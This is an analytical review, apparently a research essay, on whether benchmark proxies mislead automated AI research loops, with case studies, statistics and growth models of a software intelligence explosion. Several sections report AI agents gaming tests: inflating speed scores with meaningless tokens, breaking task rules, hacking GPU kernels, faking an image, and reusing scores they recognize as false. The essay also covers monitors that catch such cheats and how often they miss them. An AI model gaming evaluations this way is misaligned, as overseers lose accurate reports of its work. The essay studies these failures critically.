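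2. *Most practice data doesn't exist.* The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but has few records of people doing it step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. *More efficient learning wouldn't help.* A model that needs a thousandth as much data still learns nothing if there is no data.
4. *Simulation can't fill the gap.* An isolated AI can't tell whether a simulation teaches the right skill. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act, such as which products they will buy. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek.
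5. *Wide ability therefore requires wide use.* A lab cut off from the economy would improve on its own tests without gaining general ability.

This is a prediction of transfer failure between fields, with p close to zero for most work outside the lab's tests.

Reed largely exempts coding from his argument. Programs are text, so the code on the internet is a record of the work itself, and AI companies write software, so they can use their own coding models. He thinks the exemption is only partial, because even superb coding agents can't yet fully replace a software engineer. But coding is a large part of AI research, so his argument applies more to what the resulting models could do than to how fast the research could go.

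The main question is how much practice at one task helps with another. If training on code and mathematics also makes a model somewhat better at planning a renovation, then there is some useful data for renovations, and more efficient learning would help after all. Reed had seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes this way, and he thinks AI companies would have shown it if they had it. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

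### Coding benchmarks that no longer rank the best agents

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether an agent has solved each one. In September 2024, the ten best agents' scores spanned 19 points. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between any two of them.

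The top ten agents each solved between 76% and 80% of the benchmark's tasks, and together they solved 91%, so the benchmark still left room for improvement. But when it compares ten agents at once, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, and the largest gap between neighbors in the ranking was 1.4 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) used a different method on results from February and put 13 models in the leading group. It also found that top scores tend to be slightly too high on several benchmarks, by as much as 3.9 points on a test of instruction following.

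Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. When Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests from earlier research, the tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. The rejected share differed between agents by about two points, while adjacent agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the errors reversed the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs with different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of adjacent agents was mostly noise.

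A research loop that uses such a benchmark can select changes that scored well by chance. Even if two versions of an agent get different results on only a tenth of the 500 tasks, chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by 1.4 points. A loop that accepts half-point gains would therefore keep many changes that had no real effect.

Pass/fail scoring also hides real gains. ALE-Bench's official scoring, based on contest results, separates its top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead marked each run as a pass or a fail against the median human contestant, all ten tied. This was because nearly half of all runs beat the median and got no credit for how far they beat it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models again, but gave 89% of the older ones a score of zero.

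Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, has the same problem. Three models tied on a set of tasks that required reaching a threshold, such as a minimum speed. On one task where all their runs passed, one model typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast. An automated research loop that used only pass/fail results would discard the change that produced the larger speedup.

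Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for such tasks. If J is the agent's speed, J₀ the speed of a simple baseline and J₁ that of an expert's solution, then

score = log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

If the expert doubled the baseline's speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 1 and an agent that quadruples it scores 2. The maximum score prevents a single task from dominating the average. This scoring method works only if the task has a quantity to improve. Of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 had one, but none did in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

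### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was dropping the benchmark, partly because models had increasingly seen its contents in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

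OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July because of an audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

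The audit found four main kinds of flaw. OpenAI didn't test how they would affect a research loop, but each would reward the wrong behavior:

| Flaw | Effect on the score | What a loop would tend to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct solutions fail because they differ in details the prompt never mentioned | Guessing or memorizing the original code |
| Underspecified prompts | Solutions fail for missing requirements that nobody could infer | Guessing or memorizing those requirements |
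| Tests with low coverage | Incomplete solutions pass | Doing only the part that the tests check |
| Misleading prompts | Solutions that follow the instructions fail | Ignoring the instructions |

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. A model that solved everything else would score between 76% and 85%. The best score, 80.3%, is already in that range, so much of any further gain might have to come from lucky guesses or memorized code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

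Most of the earlier rise could still be real. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 of the 57 points models gained. At least 27 points therefore came from sound tasks, although models may have copied some of those solutions too.

Tests that experts write for the strongest models can also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. On those questions, an automated research loop would favor a model that made the same mistake as the answer key.

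### Code that passes the tests but would be rejected

Even a sound test may leave out much of what people want from a solution. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

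Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests, and the models' approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

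Reed uses this result to argue that an isolated AI couldn't tell whether it was improving. It is his most concrete evidence on that point, but it comes from coding, the field he largely exempts from his argument. The rate of accepted code also rose, though more slowly than SWE-bench scores, so the result falls short of his claim that scores can rise without any rise in that rate. The gap between the two growth rates was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR looked only at models that were the best available on release, the gap fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

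METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. But a loop that scored only the automated tests would not produce those instructions, because tidier code would not raise the score. The benchmark can also miss progress. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, METR mostly saw code quality improve, which the tests don't measure.

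### Errors in the grading software

The software that runs a benchmark can produce a wrong score even when the tasks and tests are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined two carefully maintained leaderboards using only their published data. On one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), agents changed airline bookings for simulated customers. A general-purpose agent scored 13 points below one built for the benchmark, which seemed to show that generality lowers performance.

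The gap arose because the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general agent often sent a last message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. The software graded 98% of the specialized agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every conversation by the benchmark's own rules, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with the specialized agent's. Most of the increase came from tasks where the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded conversations, the agent had made the change the customer needed.

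A loop that improved the general agent on this benchmark could gain up to 13 points just by changing how the agent says goodbye. Counting the graded conversations would reveal the false gain, but rerunning the test would not.

Liu found errors in other parts of the software too:

- *Cost.* HAL counted the cost of some model calls twice. The reported total was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. A loop trying to reduce costs could appear to halve them by switching to a program that HAL logs correctly.
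- *Updates.* On the other leaderboard, τ²-bench, regrading four old result files with a newer program lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. A loop that kept an old record across such an update would accept or reject new candidates for the wrong reason.
- *Records.* In 68% of HAL's airline records, the list of the agent's actions also included actions by the grader. An agent that learned from these records would be learning partly from the answer key.

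HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and posted warnings, though the old numbers remain. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more errors because other benchmarks have a similar structure and their software changes every few weeks.

### Real freelance projects

The best evidence against Reed comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that resembles paid work. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio production and 3D models, as well as programming. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

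In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The record had risen to only 4.2% before July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best result from about a year earlier.

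A model that had improved only at coding tests could hardly have done this. But the testing conditions also changed. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a large set of professional software and a second AI to criticize their work. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models. Better support explains some of the increase from 4.2% to 15.8%, but nobody has measured how much.

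The increase also doesn't show how the models learned these skills. They might have generalized from coding and mathematics, which would contradict Reed. Or companies might have built practice environments for design and video editing, one skill at a time, as Reed predicts in his first step. Every project on the index also produces a digital file, while his harder examples, such as negotiating or choosing a drone design for a war, depend on how other people or the physical world respond.

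The same benchmark also provides evidence for Reed's view that a lab can't easily judge unfamiliar work without people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. It adjusted the judge until its results for four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%. The judge then gave much higher scores than people did to two newer models:

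| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Share of the judge's gain that was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | about 20% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | about 32% |

The last column divides the increase people saw by the increase the judge reported, so it directly estimates p for a loop that relied on this judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A loop could have used it to choose between models, but would have reported three to five times as much progress as it had made. One reason for the overstatement is that GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the underlying 3D model. Using 3D modelling software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

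*AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build other AI agents and try to improve them, provides similar evidence. It reports that the models' own benchmarking did not lead to significant improvements on outside tests, and leaves the reason for future work.

### Uneven ability

On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took professionals longer were no harder for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A single ability score is therefore a poor guide to which projects a model can complete. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models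 with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

Unevenness also appears on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

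Part of this fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam's questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so they are not a fair sample of easy questions. The exam shows that the best models still make such mistakes, but it does not measure how often people will encounter them.

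Most benchmarks report only the first kind of number, the 97% rather than the 86%. A research loop might therefore discard a change that made a model more reliable, because the change would hardly affect a score already at 97%.

The errors don't fit Reed's explanation particularly well. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. A lab can generate any number of pictures with a known number of mugs, so it can train models to count objects without sending them into the economy. In this case, uneven ability seems to reflect which tasks are hard for models or what developers have worked on, rather than a lack of possible data.

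### Replies to Reed

More than a billion people use AI, and its developers can study what they do with it. For example, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents research with the freelance marketplace Upwork on how demand for freelance work is changing. AI companies can therefore keep learning from their customers while they automate research, unlike the sealed data center that Reed describes.

But this reply still implies Reed's main conclusion, that wide ability depends on wide use. Wide use also doesn't make the feedback fast or accurate. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a business plan may rate the answer within a minute, but rarely reports two years later whether the business survived. The rating is another proxy, and the result that matters takes years to observe. Businesses may also refuse to share their records. Reed considers whether AI companies could create the missing data themselves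 by building factories and recording workers, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

Another reply is that researchers replace benchmarks when they stop working. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) introduces engineering tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark, and models still have plenty of room to improve on them. On every task, at least one of the seven models tested failed to reach a full solution. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks. Claude scored higher on eight of these and GPT on six, differences that a single total would hide.

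Questions that models have already solved may remain useful too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether comparing models' written work on these questions can predict their wider ability. Pairwise comparisons by a judge predicted it better than the baseline did, but the advantage shrank when the study used only questions that more of the strongest models could solve.

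If people still have to write and check the questions, however, automation would speed up overfitting to benchmarks without speeding up their replacement. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after about five months. Changing tests also makes it harder to track progress. Dong and colleagues studied the announcements of 57 leading models and found that only a third of the results for agents could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship. New coding tests also don't help in the fields Reed is concerned with, where nobody knows how to write a test that an AI could run by itself.

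A software intelligence explosion may not require wide ability. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that automating AI research could be enough to accelerate AI progress, and METR has measured some acceleration at Anthropic. Training data for AI research is also less scarce than for most jobs, because every experiment in a lab produces a record of what the researcher tried and what happened, and a company can train models to predict or improve the outcome. Reed already accepts much of this by making an exception for coding.

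Benchmark gains don't show that an AI can do all of research, because research also takes judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but gave up on promising ideas after weak experiments. Feedback on such decisions is rare even inside a lab, since it may take months and a large training run to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

A loop that is good only at AI research would also struggle to tell whether its latest model was better at anything else. That problem could perhaps wait if the loop could first invent a system that learns any job quickly once people put it to work. Reed doubts that a lab could develop such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on, because its researchers couldn't tell which of two learning methods works better outside the lab. Nobody has yet tested this by training and selecting a model only on AI research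 and then measuring how quickly it learns an unrelated job.

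## Can AI systems detect and correct a misleading proxy?

AI systems can sometimes detect and correct a misleading proxy, but in the best-documented cases people had given them a second score to check it against. They are less reliable when they must find cheating by reading the record of an experiment. Some agents also keep using a score after recognizing that it is false.

### The self-correction argument

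Proxy overfitting is a research problem, so a system good enough to automate AI research might also be good enough to solve it. Human researchers adopted held-out tests and repeated runs because misleading results had fooled them. An AI researcher can learn the same methods and perhaps invent better ones. A misleading proxy would then delay progress only until the system detected and replaced it. AI companies also have a strong reason to train systems to detect misleading proxies, because false gains waste compute.

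Iacob and colleagues built a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. The aim, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), is to avoid the plateau that a fixed test can cause. A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, so an open-ended loop might stall after one cycle.

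Even a highly capable AI system can't detect a misleading proxy without the right evidence. Suppose a log shows a five-point gain, and either a real improvement or a lucky run could have produced exactly that log. A system that sees only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence that would differ between them.

An agent can often get this evidence itself by rerunning an experiment or reading the scoring code. But evidence of transfer failure has to come from the target or something close to it.

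### A-Evolve-Training

The clearest example of self-correction is an Amazon system described in *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026). The system trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a Kaggle contest, organized by NVIDIA, in which models solved logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule and applying it.

The system ran for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same code and data, which people had checked beforehand. One agent repeated the baseline to measure noise, and the others each explored a different kind of change. A separate agent compared the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round. The system had two scores, an internal one that the agents could measure themselves and the contest's public leaderboard:

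| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together at first. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest category, and improved its score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This raised the internal score by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The real share of the gain, p, was therefore about 0.11 in that round, compared with about 0.8 over the first two rounds.

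The system also tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score for equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. Equations were therefore not limiting the leaderboard score, although they had looked like the obvious weakness.

For round 4, the meta agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. The agents rebalanced the puzzle categories and used a reweighted score to choose among saved versions of the model. The internal score fell by four points and the leaderboard score rose by one. The final model ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human submission.

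People had already written permanent instructions that made the leaderboard authoritative, told the meta agent to watch the gap between the two scores, and required a change of direction if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. Shi and colleagues therefore overstate the system's independence when they conclude that it changed what counted as evidence.

The system did useful research by finding which part of the internal score was misleading and designing a search that relied on it less. But without the leaderboard, it would have had only internal scores of 0.79, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.93, and round 3 would have looked like its greatest success.

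The evidence that the correction worked is weaker than the evidence that the internal score was misleading. Because the scores have only two decimal places, the last leaderboard gain could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. The system also consulted the leaderboard in every round, so the leaderboard served as a validation set. Shi and colleagues do not report a private score, and they ran the campaign once, with one model and one contest.

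### AIDE²

Weco AI's system, AIDE², used a second score differently. An outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent, then gives each new version the same set of tasks and the same budget. The research agent sees a public score for each task while it works. The outer loop keeps or rejects the new version based on a private score, computed on data the research agent never sees.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Weco's September 2026 paper, reports that the system ran unattended for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

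The private scores affected many of these decisions. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the current best version on the public scores, so a loop that used only public scores could have accepted them. Some may have been real improvements, since the private scores were noisy too.

Weco then compared agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better on all of them:

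| Benchmark | Original agent | Version 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (improvement on research tasks) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The gains over the original agent held on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But the final agent's lead over the human-built one was within the noise on MLE-bench and FML-Bench. The two rewrites that the loop accepted after version 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, so some of the later gain in the private score may have been specific to the selection tasks.

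### Why AIDE² hacked less

Weco also tested the agents on GPU kernels, which the loop had not used for selection. It counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster on its own but, inside a model's training run, crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco first reported in July that the rate fell from 63% to 34%.

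The September rates are based on 38 kernel-model pairs and correspond to 21, 12 and 15 cases. If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about twice the typical chance variation. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance. As in Weco's earlier kernel study, the measure doesn't separate cheating from transfer failure, and the rate would also fall if an agent found fewer speedups of any kind.

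The cause of the fall is unknown. Noqta credits the separation between public and hidden scores, which is plausible because it stopped the outer loop from rewarding agents that did well only on what they could see. But Weco's paper states that the results do not identify which rewrites were responsible. The final agent has several safeguards that might have contributed:

- Every prompt for writing code includes a reminder that a private score will decide the result and that the solution should generalize.
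- If the agent produces almost no code, it has to try again.
- A selection rule penalizes candidates whose scores are far from those of the other top candidates, in order to avoid lucky results.

The selection rule can't explain the fall, because it never changed which candidate the agent chose when Weco replayed it on the benchmark runs. The reminder is a better explanation, and removing it from the final agent would be a simple test. If the reminder was the cause, the agents behaved better partly because people had hidden a score and the agents were told so in their prompt.

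In another case, one task's scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the system's final agent included a small patch to prevent this. Weco notes that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the fault lowered scores, so fixing it also helped the agent. A fault that raised scores would better test whether the system would give up an undeserved advantage.

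Self-correction could speed up if each improved agent were also better at improving the next. Weco tested this by using version 47 to control the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent controlled it. Three runs were too few to rule out a difference in either direction, and Weco considered a larger test too expensive.

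Weco has a commercial interest in these results. The conference organizer AI Engineer lists business uses of its research agent, including fraud detection.

### Finding cheats in long records

When no second score is available, another AI system can look for cheating in the record of what an agent did. Meta's benchmark HackBench measures how well language models do this. For *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 169 runs from 13 machine-learning research tasks, each containing at least one cheat. In 41 runs, the agents cheated on their own. In the other 128, a language model inserted a cheat into an existing run and changed the later outputs to match, so the researchers knew which commands it had added.

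The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, and only one command is a cheat. A monitor reads the whole record and lists the commands it classifies as cheating. Li and colleagues score the list using F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100, with precision of 70% and recall of 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same recall, 69%, but its precision was only 55%, so almost half of the commands it listed were false positives. Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2 points higher than GPT-5.5.

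Many of the cheats look like normal work unless the monitor understands the task. One agent, told to make a language model produce text faster, returned meaningless tokens during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. Another reported the best saved version of its model when the rules required the last one. Choosing the best version is good practice in many projects, so the monitor had to know this task's rules to recognize the cheat.

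A recall of 73% could be too low for a long research loop. At the lowest cheating rate Gray Swan measured, a monitor checking 700 experiments would have to catch 82% of cheats to miss no more than one on average. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because HackBench counts commands, and one cheat can involve several. A monitor that flags the wrong command may still draw attention to the right experiment, so the F1 scores probably understate how well monitors notice problems.

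Other features of the benchmark could make monitors look better than they are. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for natural cheats, so the benchmark omits any that it missed. Because every run contains a cheat, the scores also don't measure how often a monitor would accuse an agent that didn't cheat.

Some cases have required an outside expert. Li and colleagues report that METR found agents in the NanoGPT speedrun freezing a model's weights or stopping training as soon as the loss reached its target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to help separate these fragile results from real improvements.

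### Fixing predictions in advance

Another approach is to make it harder for a loop to explain away bad results. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a loop that trains a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. Their previous loop, modeled on autoresearch, had drifted into making small refinements to its best design.

In the new loop, an agent has to write down what it expects from each experiment and what result would prove it wrong. The loop locks this prediction when the experiment starts, so the agents can't change it to fit the result. They later add the result and an explanation to the same record.

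Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the loop, one of which could consult a database of a researcher's preferences. Each version completed 27 experiments, and the two rejected 20 and 19 of their hypotheses. In one experiment, the score rose by 2.6 points, but the loop rejected the hypothesis because the agent had predicted a gain of at least three.

The high rejection rate shows that the agents recorded failures when they could have presented some of them as successes. It doesn't show that the loop was good at finding false gains, because the 2.6-point gain may have been real, and a loop that makes poor predictions will also reject most of its predictions.

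Two failed experiments led to the best robot controller in the study. The controller learned by copying an expert program, and neither experiment had made it better at avoiding obstacles. When the agents investigated, they found that the expert never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million examples. They added sidestepping and braking to the expert's behavior and retrained the controller, which raised its score from 78.7 to 91.0. A loop that kept only changes that raised the score would have discarded both experiments without investigating why they failed.

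However, the study can't show how much the locked predictions contributed, because both versions used them. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one kind of problem, in simulation, and a different researcher operated each version.

Locked predictions don't make the score more reliable either. The study's highest result, 92.4, came from adding a collision filter to a finished controller. The loop tried five filter settings and picked the best one using the same obstacle densities used for the final score. Zhang and colleagues disclose this and warn that their margin of error doesn't account for it.

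### Building a better test

A system that detects a misleading proxy still needs a better target. Repairing the existing test may be easier than replacing it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that tries to cheat a benchmark's scoring program with another that fixes the flaws. A successful cheat is an independent signal that the benchmark is flawed, since it shows that an agent can raise its score without doing the work.

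Creating a new test is harder. Li and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents. It had ten rounds to make ten tasks as difficult as possible for two models. Impossible tasks would have met that goal, so AI judges also checked whether each version was valid, correct, feasible and useful.

Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. It was saturated from the start, so it would have been of little use for measuring further progress. People then chose the subjects of two other benchmarks and gave the agent either a one-sentence description or detailed instructions with selected source material:

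| Benchmark subject | Opus 5's score, one-sentence description | Opus 5's score, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's objection | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Human advice also helped when the agent got stuck. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make a model worse, Muse Spark still scored above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two versions, one with three pieces of advice from a person, such as giving the solver a job that takes several hours, and one without. The agent brought Muse Spark's score down to 64 with the advice, but only to 88 without it.

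The AI judges caught faults that the difficulty scores would not have shown. In one run, they rejected the hardest version so far because it wasn't feasible, and the agent later produced a harder version that passed every check. The judges also detected when a task's files gave away the answers.

Muse Spark created the benchmarks, attempted them and served as the judge, so it could have missed the same flaw in all three roles. The result without human direction comes from a single run. A harder benchmark is not necessarily a better proxy, and Li and colleagues did not test whether improving on these benchmarks would make an agent better at research. They think nobody yet knows how to delegate to AI the judgement of which problems are worth measuring.

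### Knowing that a score is false

An agent that recognizes a false score may use it anyway. Both models in InnovationEval repeated runs despite recognizing that this would inflate their results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that asking agents to review their own work reduced false gains in some settings and increased them in others.

Instructions help some models more than others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and tested six models with and without a rule about validation in the prompt. The rule reduced GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62% to 38%. The rates for two Claude models and two Gemini models started between 66% and 79% and fell by 5 to 9 points, within the margin of error. Kimi's rate stayed at about 21%, partly because many of its runs recorded no experiments. These rates don't show how often agents cheat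 in ordinary research without planted shortcuts, or whether they knew they were cheating.

Understanding a proxy's weaknesses helps an agent exploit them as well as correct them. When researchers at Anthropic set a practical limit on submissions in the weak-to-strong study, the agents used their submissions more carefully and continued to cheat.

The Amazon system had no such incentive in round 4, because its instructions made the leaderboard the goal. If people had told it to maximize the internal score, finding that extra work on equations raised that score would have been a reason to do more of it. A more capable system might have discovered this sooner, but it would still have needed a reason to respond as its developers wanted.

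## How much would false gains slow self-improvement?

False gains would delay self-improvement, but they would stop it from accelerating only if they became more common as AI systems improved, or if research loops accepted too many harmful changes. Nobody has measured whether either is happening. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since late 2025 as before, but most of the evidence outsiders can check comes from benchmarks.

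### The growth model

In Eth and Davidson's account of a software intelligence explosion, better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first.

Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling in efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and the third takes about 1.1 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop this first. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three months, the third takes 4.5, and progress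 keeps slowing.

A standard model from the economics of growth expresses the same idea as a formula. If S is the level of the software and g is its percentage growth rate, then

g = a × S^λ × S^(−β) = a × S^(λ − β)

The first term, a, sets the starting pace. S^λ is the contribution of research effort. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, but λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. S^(−β) represents ideas getting harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

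Eth and Davidson use r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If researchers never duplicate work, λ is 1 and r is 1/β, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. With r at 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. With r at 0.7, each takes 35% longer, but progress could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

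They conclude that r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. In this model, S is only the ability to do AI research, so it could grow explosively even if Reed is right that this ability won't spread to most other work.

### If the real share stays constant

Eth and Davidson measure software, once AI does all the research, by its practical effect on further AI research. A false gain therefore adds nothing to S. Their model has no term for false gains, but multiplying the growth rate by p, the real share of a measured gain, adds one:

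g = p × a × S^(λ − β)

This extension is illustrative, and the values of p, λ and β below are invented. If p is always 0.5, software improves half as fast as recorded in the loop's log, and every doubling takes twice as long. The doublings in the toy model would take 4, 3 and 2.25 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, and the explosion would come after 16 months instead of eight. Growth would still accelerate, because p changes the pace but not the exponent.

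Halving the pace can greatly reduce how much software improves over a fixed period. In the example with r at 0.7, software would improve about 10-fold in the time it would otherwise have improved 30-fold.

A constant p can also mislead forecasters about whether growth will accelerate. Suppose measured software has doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of research, which suggests that r is above 1. If only half of each measured doubling was real, the true r is 0.75, and growth will slow.

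That correction is probably modest for the older data. Some of Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from image recognition, where Recht and colleagues found that most of the progress carried over to new images. If forecasters base the starting pace on research whose gains were mostly real, false gains will slow progress below the forecast only to the extent that automated loops produce a smaller share of real gains than the people they replace.

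### If the real share changes

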